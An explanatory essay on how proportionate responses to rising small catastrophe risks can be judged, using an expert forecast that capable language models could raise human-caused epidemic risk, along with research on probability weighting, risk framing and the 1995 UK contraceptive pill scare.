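# How decision makers react to rising but still small probabilities of catastrophe

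## What would a proportionate response to a rising small risk look like?

Some dangers, such as a pandemic, a large asteroid impact, a nuclear war or an AI system that escapes human control, are unlikely in any given year but would be disastrous. Too few such events are on record to show how often they occur, so governments and the public depend on estimates. These estimates change when new data arrive, a technology changes what a criminal can do, or a panel of forecasters revises its figure. Often the new estimate is several times the old one but still small.

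The cost of a proportionate response matches the amount it lowers the probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the loss at stake. Such a response avoids the two main errors, dismissal and alarm. Dismissal means treating a small probability as zero, and alarm means treating it as near certain, whatever its size. Applying this definition takes some arithmetic, using numbers from a 2025 forecast.

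### From 0.3% to 1.5%

The forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. They estimated how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how that figure would change if large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) reached certain abilities. In one of the thirteen scenarios, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year without that assumption and 1.5% with it. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

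The baseline is 0.3%, the probability before the change. Subtracting it from the new figure of 1.5% gives the absolute increase, 1.2 percentage points, and dividing the new figure by it gives the relative increase, a factor of five. In the 1-in-X format, the probability rises from about 1 in 333 to about 1 in 67. All of these are correct, but a reader who is told only "five times" cannot work out the others.

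Each probability also has a time window, the period it covers, which here is a single year. Suppose the yearly risk p stayed constant and one year's outcome had no bearing on the next. The chance of at least one epidemic in n years would then be 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the two forecasts would look like this:

| Time window | Baseline | After the rise | Absolute increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
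| One week | 0.006% | 0.029% | 0.023 points | 5.0 |
| One year | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 points | 5.0 |
| Ten years | 3% | 14% | 11 points | 4.7 |
| One century | 26% | 78% | 52 points | 3.0 |

The experts forecast the risk for only one year, so the rows for longer periods assume it stays constant, which is a rough assumption for a fast-moving technology. Still, the same estimate sounds like something a minister should plan for when expressed as 14% in a decade, but not as 0.029% this week.

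Time windows matter as much for AI catastrophe itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading AI models estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Their median estimate on 10 September 2026 was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last figure is 1,230 times the first only because it covers a longer window. Estimates of p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, are also hard to compare, because people use different windows and different ideas of what counts as a catastrophe.

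The press emphasized the ratio when it covered the epidemic study. TIME ran the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The article gives both percentages further down, but it opens with the claim that human-caused pandemics are five times more likely than a year earlier, as does the print version, Perrigo (2025), in *In the Loop*. The experts surveyed had not compared two years. They had answered a hypothetical question about AI passing the virology test, which most of them did not expect until after 2030. In a separate experiment, the Institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a group of top virologists, so the condition had been met. The headline is therefore a reasonable inference, provided the experts would have stood by their answers once they knew this.

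### What a reduction in risk is worth

Economists use expected loss, the probability of an event times the damage it would do, to judge whether the 1.2-point rise justifies a response. Expected deaths from the epidemic are at least 300 a year at the baseline (0.3% of 100,000) and at least 1,500 after the rise, an increase of at least 1,200. These are minimums because an epidemic must kill at least 100,000 people to count.

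An action is worth taking if its cost is less than the reduction in probability times the loss, or C < (p₀ − p₁) × L. Here p₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the action, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the loss from the catastrophe, and C is the cost of the action over the same period the probabilities cover.

The survey gives p₀ and p₁ for one package of safeguards. When the experts supposed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise a live influenza virus, their median estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also supposed that AI companies had protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The safeguards therefore reduce the estimated risk by 0.85 percentage points, or at least 850 expected deaths a year. The abstract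 of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives 1.5% and later 0.4% but omits the 1.25%, so subtracting its two figures gives 1,100 deaths, which is wrong.

Comparing 850 deaths with a sum of money requires a price for a death, and the Institute's surveys imply very different prices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a later panel about outbreaks that cause 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which implies $10 million a death. The 2026 forecasts by AI models pair the same number of deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million each. The safeguards are worth at least $8.5 billion a year at the higher price and about $1.9 billion at the lower. A programme that cost $500 million a year would be justified at either price, but one that cost $5 billion would be justified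 only at the higher price.

The formula does not include the relative increase. If the risk of the same epidemic rose from one in a billion to five in a billion, that would also be a fivefold increase, but undoing it would prevent only 0.0004 expected deaths a year. A rise from 20% to 21.2% is an increase by a factor of only 1.06, yet undoing it would prevent 1,200, as many as in the forecast. Strictly, even the absolute increase is a proxy, because the formula depends on what an action would achieve. A rise that nobody can reverse justifies no spending on prevention, though it may justify spending on vaccines and hospitals, which reduce the loss. And a measure that would have cut the original 0.3% cheaply was already worth taking before chatbots existed.

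The size of the loss matters just as much. In October 2026 a technician at a Siberian laboratory died of plague, and the forecasting group Sentinel put the chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next twelve months at 0.7%. That probability lies between the two epidemic figures, but the minimum expected death toll it implies is seven. Alexander (2026) reported in *Top Forecasters On The Plague* that the group thought the incident deserved monitoring "but not alarm", which is about what the cost rule recommends.

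A dismissive response to the AI forecast would be to leave DNA orders unscreened because 98.5% of years would pass without such an epidemic. An alarmed response would be to close virology laboratories or ban chatbots because of the headline, without asking how much of the 1.2 points either step would remove or what the downsides would be. Alarm often goes with probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. Probability weighting, the tendency to give stated small probabilities too much weight in choices, also pushes people toward alarm.

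The ratio by which a risk has risen can be very informative, because many measures cut a risk by a fraction instead of a fixed number of points. If order screening halved the risk at any level, it would remove 0.15 points from a 0.3% risk and 0.75 points from a 1.5% risk, so it would be worth five times as much after the rise. An official who knows that last year's screening budget was right can apply the ratio to it directly, but without a baseline like this, the ratio isn't enough to set a budget.

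A large ratio can also be a sign of a new mechanism. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the 2025 study, told TIME that safety experts had long seen the difficulty of troubleshooting as a bottleneck for terrorist groups, and that with AI the expertise "could become accessible to many, many more people". A new route to disaster calls for new countermeasures, such as protection against jailbreaks, which had no purpose in biosecurity before chatbots could give laboratory advice.

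Lead time is another reason to consider how many times over a risk has multiplied, even while it is still small. A screening law takes years to draft, pass and enforce. If a 1.5% risk rose fivefold twice more in that time, it would reach 37.5%, and a government that waited for a frightening number would begin too late. The ratio also matters near an action threshold, a risk level set in advance to trigger a specific response. With a threshold of 1% a year, a rise from 0.05% to 0.25% triggers nothing, but another fivefold rise would trigger the response.

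### Can anyone see the next rise coming?

Such extrapolation can easily mislead, though. A forecaster who says 1.5% today and expects to say 7.5% next year already believes the probability is higher than 1.5% and should say so now. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general principle. The probability one holds before seeing the evidence must equal the average of the probabilities one might hold afterward, each weighted by how likely one is to end up holding it.

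The principle puts a ceiling on expected rises. Let q be the chance that an estimate of 0.3% will later reach 1.5%. In the remaining cases the estimate cannot go below zero, so q × 1.5% can be at most 0.3%, and q at most 20%. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, states the general version: nobody should see more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. An expert who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the virology test by early 2026 had thereby allowed at most a one-in-five chance of its passing by then. Since most of the panel expected the result after 2030, their answers hang together. (The constraint binds each person, and medians across a panel can break it without anyone being inconsistent.)

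The direction in which an estimate will move can be quite predictable, so long as the average expected change is zero, though people often state the principle as if it ruled this out. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is going down a river that has, with 80% probability, a waterfall two miles ahead. A sign at the one-mile mark will say "No waterfall" if there is none. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the passenger's risk of death starts at 8%. There is an 80% chance that the passenger will see no sign, which raises the risk to 10%, and a 20% chance of a sign, which lowers it to zero. The passenger should therefore expect to become more worried, but only by two percentage points. Many risks from technology are also small and depend on a likely development, and for them a modest rise is not evidence that the earlier figure was careless.

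Carlsmith's earlier estimate failed the test. It put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would arrive by then at 65%, which implies a risk of about 8% once such AI exists. But Carlsmith expected that actually facing such machines would be far more frightening than an 8% risk would warrant, and concluded that the 5% had been too low. Carlsmith thought that gut feelings respond to what is close and concrete, so the fear would come only when the machines did, even though Carlsmith had already forecast that they would probably arrive.

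Dismissal looks worse in this light than under the cost rule. Carlsmith considers the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million, for the probability of AI catastrophe. Anyone who holds that estimate must be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would push it above 0.2%. (Thorstad now thinks the figure is too high and doubts that such estimates make good methodological sense.) Rounding the risk to exactly zero is more extreme, since no evidence, however strong, can raise a probability of zero. Estimates that move too much are also suspect. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) proved that a rational person's beliefs must on average become more certain as they move, so an estimate that keeps swinging widely without becoming more certain suggests overreaction to news.

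The Institute told TIME that it planned to ask the same experts again after AI passed the virology test. The closest evidence on whether estimates rose comes from a later panel of 77 people: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They gave their forecasts after August 2025, months after the o3 result, and their median for 2028 was still 0.3%. These were different people, but their question was if anything broader, since it also counted economic damage, so a fivefold rise should have been visible.

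The same panel then learned the outcome of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All three core tasks were completed by 6.6% of those with internet access alone and 5.2% of those who also had LLMs, a difference well within chance. The median forecaster had predicted 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the LLM group. Of the 65 members who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. A calibrated panel should respond this way to surprising good news, though the result covers only the models of summer 2025, and much stronger ones have followed.

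The panel also considered a repeat of the trial in which LLMs made novices five times as successful. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double. A fivefold change in one step of a long process need not change the final risk fivefold, which is another reason to distrust a ratio given without its baseline.

### When the probabilities are guesses

The analysis so far has assumed that the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates are reliable enough to calculate with. The main objection to the cost rule is that probability estimates for catastrophes are not that reliable, and that an irreversible loss warrants more caution than multiplying its probability by its size would suggest.

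The economist Martin Weitzman made the technical case in 2009 with what he called the dismal theorem. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) summarises it as showing that cost-benefit analysis cannot assess risks with fat tails, meaning risks whose probability falls off slowly as the damage grows. As a rough example, suppose an epidemic with ten times the death toll is only ten times less likely. Then every tenfold step adds as many expected deaths as the step before. Applied to the 1.2-point rise, this gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year if we count epidemics of up to a million deaths, and about 14,700 if we count up to the whole population of eight billion. The estimate depends on the largest epidemic we include, and nobody has data on epidemics in that range. In Weitzman's model the loss had no upper limit, and the expected loss could become infinite.

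The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, an even chance that 400 people die, and the certain death of 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case. He would address the first case before the others because he thinks losing 200 million people is far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. He feared that governments would in practice put the first case last.

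Neither argument requires abandoning the rule. William Nordhaus, Robert Pindyck, Antony Millner and others focused their replies to Weitzman on his model's formula for turning consumption into welfare, which lets welfare fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Millner proposed an alternative in which catastrophes contribute less to the total. The number of deaths is also limited by the size of the population. Infinite losses would justify unlimited spending against every conceivable catastrophe, so they cannot help anyone choose between an asteroid defence and a DNA-screening law. Sunstein's position fits the rule because he asks for a version of cost-benefit analysis that gives catastrophic losses extra weight, and that weight can be included in the loss L. The public may not share his preference. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 survey results, and in 13 of them people were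 more willing to accept the rare large disaster than the equivalent steady toll, though most of the scenarios involved fewer than a thousand deaths.

Uncertainty about the probability itself is harder to deal with. One approach is to use the cost rule to work out how large a reduction in risk would justify the safeguards. If they cost $1 billion a year and the epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage, they pay for themselves by lowering the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points. A decision maker then needs to know only whether the true reduction is more than 0.1 points, not whether it is 0.85 or 0.3. But a quarter of the later panel put the entire risk at 0.005% or less, and at 0.005% eliminating it would be worth only $50 million a year. Another quarter put it at 1% or more. A decision maker who gives the two figures equal credence should act as if the risk were about 0.5%, so under the cost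 rule this kind of uncertainty favours action. The critic can fairly object that the equal credence is also invented. Evidence shifted the panel, and the gap between its upper and lower quarters narrowed considerably after members had seen the trial result and one another's forecasts.

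## Why do people ignore some small probabilities and overreact to others?

The cost rule multiplies a loss by its probability, but people making choices seem to multiply it by something else. Prospect theory, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people choose between risky options, replaces each stated probability p with a weight w(p), which measures how much that probability counts in the choice. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated:

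w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

If the exponent were 1, the weight would equal the probability. An exponent below 1 raises the weight of small probabilities and lowers the weight of large ones.

| Probability | Weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.018 | 5.9 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 1.5% | 0.052 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

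Both probabilities in the epidemic forecast, 0.3% and 1.5%, get much more weight than they should, but the fivefold rise between them only triples the weight. When p is small, the denominator of w(p) is close to 1, so w(p) is roughly p^0.69, and multiplying p by five multiplies the weight by 5^0.69, or about three.

Someone who follows the formula can therefore look either alarmed or sluggish. Reducing the risk from 1.5% back to 0.3% removes 1.2 percentage points of probability but 3.4 points of weight, so this person would pay almost three times what the cost rule allows. But they were already willing to pay six times what the rule allows to eliminate the original 0.3% risk, so the extra concern is modest by comparison. They would also pay about twice as much per point to remove the last 0.3 points as to remove the 1.2 points above them, because removing the last 0.3 points makes them completely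 safe.

The 0.69 is a median from 25 graduate students, and the smallest probability they considered was 1%, so the weight for 0.3% is an extrapolation. Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, estimated weights for 91 people, most of them students in Rome, from hypothetical losses of up to €10,000. The median weight for a 5% risk was 0.11, which matches the formula. Individual weights ran from 0.02 to 0.60, or from less than half the actual probability to twelve times it.

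The curve also depends on what people stand to lose. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009), in *Exaggerated Risk*, had students choose between, for example, a 1% chance of losing luggage worth £400 and insurance costing £20. Other students saw the same numbers presented as a plain gamble. At the lowest probability, almost everyone was cautious in both versions. As the probability rose, the share of cautious choices fell to 17% in the gambles but only to 60% in the insurance version. Each group had just 15 students, but four further experiments found similar results and linked the extra caution to how easily people could recall such events, even though the odds were printed in front of them.

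### Learning a risk by living with it

People who learn the odds by trial and error tend to underweight small probabilities, the opposite of the mistake people make when they read the odds. In one demonstration, participants chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss. They first preferred the sure loss, as the formula predicts, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds they preferred the gamble. Greg Barron and Ido Erev reported this reversal for repeated choices in 2003. A year later, with Ralph Hertwig and Elke Weber, they found the same pattern when people sampled the possible outcomes and then chose once. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, call the pattern extremely robust.

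Small samples account for much of people's neglect of small probabilities. Someone who draws ten times from an option with a 1-in-20 chance of a loss has a 60% chance of never seeing the loss. Critics doubt that this neglect reflects how people weigh probabilities. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* points out that most of the evidence came from minor variations on one sampling design, in which people who were told the odds and people who learned by sampling differed in what they knew as well as in how they had learned it. A person who never drew the loss may not know that it exists.

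Under either account, people who have never seen a disaster will tend to discount it, so the dispute matters less than it might seem for predicting how people will react to a real danger. Perfors and Van Dam give the example of motorcycling, which kills about 1 in 10,000 riders. Most people never know a victim, so from experience they will put the risk at zero, while the few who do know one will put it much too high.

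People judging the risk of a catastrophe that nobody has lived through, such as a full-scale nuclear war, have two sources of information that push their judgments in opposite directions. One is a description, such as a forecaster's percentage, which they will probably overweight if they attend to it. The other is a long run of years in which nothing happened, which is very weak evidence about whether the risk has changed. Ten quiet years have a probability of 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. People who judge by experience will therefore feel as safe as before, even after a fivefold rise in the risk.

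*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments in which people had both the stated odds and repeated experience to go on. The 841 undergraduates each chose a house on a simulated map 400 times, earning points each round. Houses in two of the three villages had a 0.9% chance of a disaster per round, and a table of the odds and damage stayed on the screen throughout. For half of the rounds, houses in the dangerous villages earned 25% fewer points on average than those in the safe one, but participants still chose them 48% of the time.

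Participants became much more likely to move away after their own house was struck, but only a little more likely after seeing neighbouring houses destroyed. They also reacted more strongly to a rare disaster that destroyed 90% of a village than to frequent small ones, although the risk to any one house was identical. The participants were students playing for about $2.50, and they had hundreds of chances to recover, which real disasters don't offer. But if the weak response to near misses carries over to real disasters, the public will learn much less from a narrowly avoided catastrophe than risk analysts hope.

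### Averages that describe nobody

The curve describes a typical person, but there may be no typical response to very unlikely losses. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss at every level except 1%, where the bids split into two groups, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding far more than the expected loss of four cents.

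A second experiment raised the loss to $40, which made the insurance worth 40 cents. The split appeared again, and 50 rounds of practice did not remove it. McClelland and colleagues compared it to the way people seem either to dismiss real hazards or to worry about them too much.

If half of a group bid nothing for the $40 insurance and the other half bid 80 cents, the average bid would be 40 cents, which equals the expected loss. A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that people respond to small risks in proportion, when half dismissed the risk and the other half bid double the expected loss. An opinion poll that reports only average concern about a catastrophe can mislead in the same way.

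In other insurance experiments, people neglected small probabilities without also overreacting to them. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses (1977)* reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people overweight small probabilities. One of the two explanations it offers is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability falls below some threshold. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) suggests that a sensible person might behave this way because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort, which for many people outweigh anything they could gain from insuring.

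People may ignore a small risk until it crosses some threshold, then overreact to it. Sunstein (2002) describes some risks as "off-screen" until something draws attention to them, after which people behave as though they had gone from safe to unsafe. If there is such a threshold, a fivefold rise that stays below it would not change a person's behavior, while a much smaller rise that crosses it could take them from paying nothing to paying too much. Once people notice a risk, its exact size may hardly matter. Sunstein reports that Howard Kunreuther and colleagues asked people what insurance premium they would pay against a risk of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000, and the average was the same for all three. Each person saw only one of the risks, and a probability that small is hard to judge with nothing to compare it to.

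Sunstein points out that one person can often reasonably treat a 1-in-500,000 risk of death as zero. But if 200 million people face that risk, the expected toll is 400 deaths, and a regulator who also treats it as zero makes a serious mistake.

People seem less likely to dismiss a small risk when its probability is vague. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with large stakes and very small chances of loss, in which many people would pay nothing for protection and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous instead of exact, fewer people paid nothing, and the rest paid even more. Forecasts of catastrophe are nearly always ambiguous. Admitting the uncertainty may therefore make some people take seriously a risk they would otherwise have ignored, but it may also alarm those who were already paying too much.

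### When the outcome frightens people

Probability neglect is a more extreme insensitivity to probability than the weighting curve describes. Its best-known demonstration is an experiment about electric shocks in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that the curve becomes flatter in the middle when an outcome stirs emotion, so people react strongly to the difference between impossible and possible but weakly to changes in probability between possible and certain. Participants imagined an experiment that carried either a 1% or a 99% chance of a bad outcome and stated what they would pay to avoid it.

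*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports that the median payment to avoid a $20 penalty was 18 times as high when its probability was 99% as when it was 1%. To avoid a short, painful but harmless shock, people paid $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, only 1.4 times as much. In the table above, the weight of 99% is about 24 times that of 1%, so the formula roughly fits the payments for the penalty but is far off for the shock.

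The evidence from the shock study is limited, because nobody in it received a shock and a related result from the same paper has not held up. In that related experiment, which had 40 participants, 70% preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to $50 when either prize had a 1% chance, but only 35% did when the prize was certain. A replication with 7,218 people found 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The replication did not include the shock question, but it leaves the general theory with weaker support than textbooks suggest. *A shocking experiment*, which used lotteries involving painful shocks, found the familiar inverted-S pattern of weighting, meaning that people distorted the probabilities but did not ignore them.

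Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Harvard students who read a plain description would pay an average of $241 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk and $59 to remove a 1-in-1,000,000 risk. That is a fourfold difference for a tenfold difference in risk, quite close to the 4.9-fold difference that the weighting formula implies. Other students read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful, and their averages were $250 and $211. Most groups had fewer than 20 students, so the exact amounts mean little. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), by the same two researchers, summarises the arsenic result as no variation at all across the tenfold range, and describes similar neglect of probability in how governments respond to shark attacks and terrorism.

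*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) provides the best evidence on how people think when they make risky choices. The researchers first asked 40 students what they would pay to avoid various side effects of a drug. The students then chose between drugs, and separately between money lotteries that used the prices they had given. For example, someone who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might choose between a drug with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia. The expected costs are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so the insomnia drug is the better choice. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome will choose the fever drug, because they would pay less to avoid fever than insomnia.

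The students picked the option with the better expected value 61% of the time when money was at stake and 49% of the time when the stakes were drug side effects. On average, they reversed 46% of their choices between the two versions. Comparing the worst outcomes and ignoring probability was a more common strategy for side effects than for money. Another study tracked which information people looked up and found that they paid less attention to probabilities when choosing between drugs than when money was at stake.

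People may ignore some small probabilities and overreact to others even without fear. Perfors and Van Dam ran two online experiments in which the bad outcome was losing all of one's points. In the first, with 519 people, one group chose between a safe option and a better-paying one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of total loss, and slightly preferred the safe one. The other group chose between an option with a 1-in-10,000 chance of total loss and one fifteen times as dangerous, and strongly preferred the more dangerous one. People seemed to notice whether a risk of ruin existed, but to focus on the gains when both options had one.

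In the first experiment, the dangerous option was the better bet for participants with few points, so the second experiment, with 485 people, made the probabilities ten times larger. This made the less risky option much better for everyone, yet a small majority of the second group still preferred the dangerous one. The preference disappeared when the same people set a strategy for 2,000 rounds, which suggests that they were slightly sensitive to the difference in risk. Starting with 3,000 or 7,000 points made no difference to choices in either experiment. The obvious weakness is the small stakes, because 1,000 points were worth ten cents and losing everything meant losing less than a dollar.

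The two groups also matter for how a government might present a dangerous technology. Someone who compares it with a risk-free alternative may reject it because of a very small chance of disaster. If the alternative also carries a small chance of disaster, the same person may treat the two risks as equal and choose whichever offers the larger benefit, even when one is fifteen times as likely to end in disaster.

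### A loss that everyone shares

People may pay less to avoid a loss that everyone suffers together, as in a catastrophe, than one they suffer alone, such as lost luggage. Manghi and Di Cagno gave each of their 91 participants €20 with a 5% chance of losing it, then asked for the most they would pay to remove the risk. A randomly drawn price decided whether they bought the protection, so it was in their interest to answer truthfully. Each participant answered for two versions. In one, the computer drew separately for each person, and in the other a single draw decided whether everyone in the room lost the money. On average, participants were willing to pay €2.21 to remove the individual risk and €1.92 to remove the shared one.

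Both amounts are well above the expected loss of €1, as the weighting curve predicts, but people valued protection from the shared risk 13% less, although their own chance of losing the money was the same. Free riding, the usual explanation for low spending on common dangers, can't explain the gap, because each payment protected only the person who made it. The participants also said how much of an imagined €100,000 they would give up to eliminate a risk, and the averages were about €54,500 for fatal illness and €41,700 for nuclear war. This comparison is much looser because the two events differ in likelihood and in who else might be expected to pay.

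Manghi and Di Cagno suspect that a loss hurts less when others suffer it too. Their regression does not support this, because the gap was no larger or smaller among participants who were more averse to losses. Only probability weighting came close to predicting the gap, which was smaller among the people who most exaggerated a 5% risk. Some participants may also have minded a shared loss less because it did not put them behind the others in the room.

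The direction of the effect fits most of the survey results that Rheinberger and Treich collected, but it is awkward for Sunstein's view that catastrophic losses deserve extra weight. The size of the effect doesn't show much about what people would pay to prevent a pandemic, because the participants were mostly students facing a 5% risk with €20 at stake. That risk is more than three times the higher of the two epidemic estimates.

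## Does "the risk has doubled" move people more than the two numbers do?

Most experiments on small risks give people a single probability. News of a rising risk involves two, the baseline and the new figure, but a reporter can print only the ratio. Readers who see only "the risk has doubled" have to guess both probabilities. Researchers have shown many times that a ratio presented alone is persuasive. It is less clear how the ratio affects people who also have both probabilities, though they may still respond to it, especially if the writer points it out.

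### A ratio with no baseline

Stone, Yates and Parker (1994), in *Risk Communication*, compared two ways of describing a safer product. Some people read that it had half the risk of the ordinary product, and others read the actual risks of both. The researchers gave the price of the ordinary product and asked what people would pay for the safer one. Those who read that the risk was halved offered more, which the researchers took as a sign of greater caution.

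A follow-up suggests why. Stone, Sieck and colleagues (2003), in *Foreground:background salience*, asked 269 students about a toothpaste that reduced cases of serious gum disease from 30 in 5,000 users to 15 in 5,000. The risk falls only from 0.6% to 0.3% across all users, but the improvement looks larger to someone who thinks only about the 30 and the 15, because half the harm disappears. The students offered 61 cents more for the safer toothpaste when a display pictured only the people harmed than when pie charts showed everyone at risk. "Half the risk" also leaves out the 5,000, so it should have a similar effect to the display of only the people harmed.

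Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors can describe a treatment's benefit as either a relative or an absolute reduction in risk. In *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, a systematic review published by Cochrane, Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) concluded that a benefit probably seems larger and persuades more people when it is presented as a relative reduction. They were unsure whether the relative format helps people choose in line with their own values, and warned that it could mislead them.

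People can react much more strongly to a relative change in risk than to the same change in absolute terms. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms, and 15% when they read the same benefit in absolute terms. Expertise does not seem to prevent this. In a 2011 experiment about a drug that lowered mortality but had more side effects than existing ones, 94% of doctors called it effective when they read the relative reduction, and 68% when they read that it cut mortality by two percentage points. The figures for patients were 90% and 67%.

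Most later work has found the same. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found 17 comparisons of how relative reductions and other formats affect what people intend to do. The relative reduction had the stronger effect in 14 of them, and the difference was not statistically significant in the other three. Many of the studies in the review asked people what they would do without checking what they did.

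Farmer and colleagues wanted to know what people think the actual risks are when they are given only a ratio. In March 2019 they arranged for the BBC News website to run two versions of a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking. One version reported that people who ate mushrooms more than twice a week had a 50% lower risk than people who rarely ate them. The other gave the two risks, about 9 in 100 and 19 in 100. A link at the end led to a survey, which 1,093 readers completed.

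Of those who had read the 50% version, 189 had to estimate the two risks. Their median guesses, 9 and 17 in 100, were close to the true figures only because individual errors cancelled out. About 97% of these readers got the numbers wrong, the median error on the higher risk was 11 points, and 30 of them gave answers in which mushrooms raised the risk. Readers of the version that stated both risks recalled them with a median error of zero, and they found their version just as interesting and as easy to follow.

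The respondents were mostly well educated, with an average age of 52, and had chosen to take part. They probably had some idea of how common memory problems are. Farmer and colleagues doubt that the average guess would be as good for a risk of 1 in 10,000, and it would probably be worse for a catastrophe that nobody has experienced. A ratio also multiplies whatever error a reader starts with. If one reader of the "5 Times More Likely" headline assumes that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic used to be 0.01%, and another assumes 5%, the first will now put it at 0.05% and the second at 25%, when the forecast was 1.5%. The same headline can leave one reader dismissive and another alarmed.

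Feelings about the outcome also affect how people read a ratio. Heard and Rakow (2022), in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, showed 85 students identical graphs of relative risk, labelled either as lung cancer from smoking or as car crashes from speeding. The students rated cancer as riskier, but ratings for cancer rose less than ratings for crashes as the risk increased. A second study with 100 people found the same. Rating cancer higher may have been reasonable, since the graphs gave no baselines and the outcomes may differ in severity. The weaker response to increases in cancer risk is harder to justify, although cancer ratings may have had less room to rise because the scale had a maximum.

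### The 1995 pill warning

The best-known case of a "doubled" risk outside the laboratory is a British warning about contraceptive pills. On 19 October 1995 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, an official advisory body, announced that "third-generation" pills doubled the risk of venous thromboembolism, a blood clot in a vein, compared with older pills. The studies behind the warning had found a clot in about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills and about 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones, an absolute increase of 0.014 percentage points.

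The Independent's *The risks of telling all* reported in 1996 that the committee had also given some baseline information, a rate per 10,000 women. It cited a Bristol survey in which 12% of women stopped taking the pill immediately. Others came back to it or switched brands. *The impact of the October 1995 pill scare* tracked prescriptions at 100 general practices and found that after six months the share of women aged 16 to 50 with a prescription for any contraceptive pill had fallen by only 3.5%.

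That modest fall, along with any shorter lapses, was enough to raise conceptions and abortions. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, compared the change in births and abortions around October 1995 with the change around the previous October. They estimated that the warning raised conceptions by about 7% and abortions by about 9%. They found no similar jump around October 1996 or October 1997, so the season can't explain the rise. The effect was strongest among women under 25 and women of lower socioeconomic status. The Independent reported an estimate of 30,000 extra conceptions and 10,000 extra abortions, and other estimates put the extra abortions at 13,000 or 14,000.

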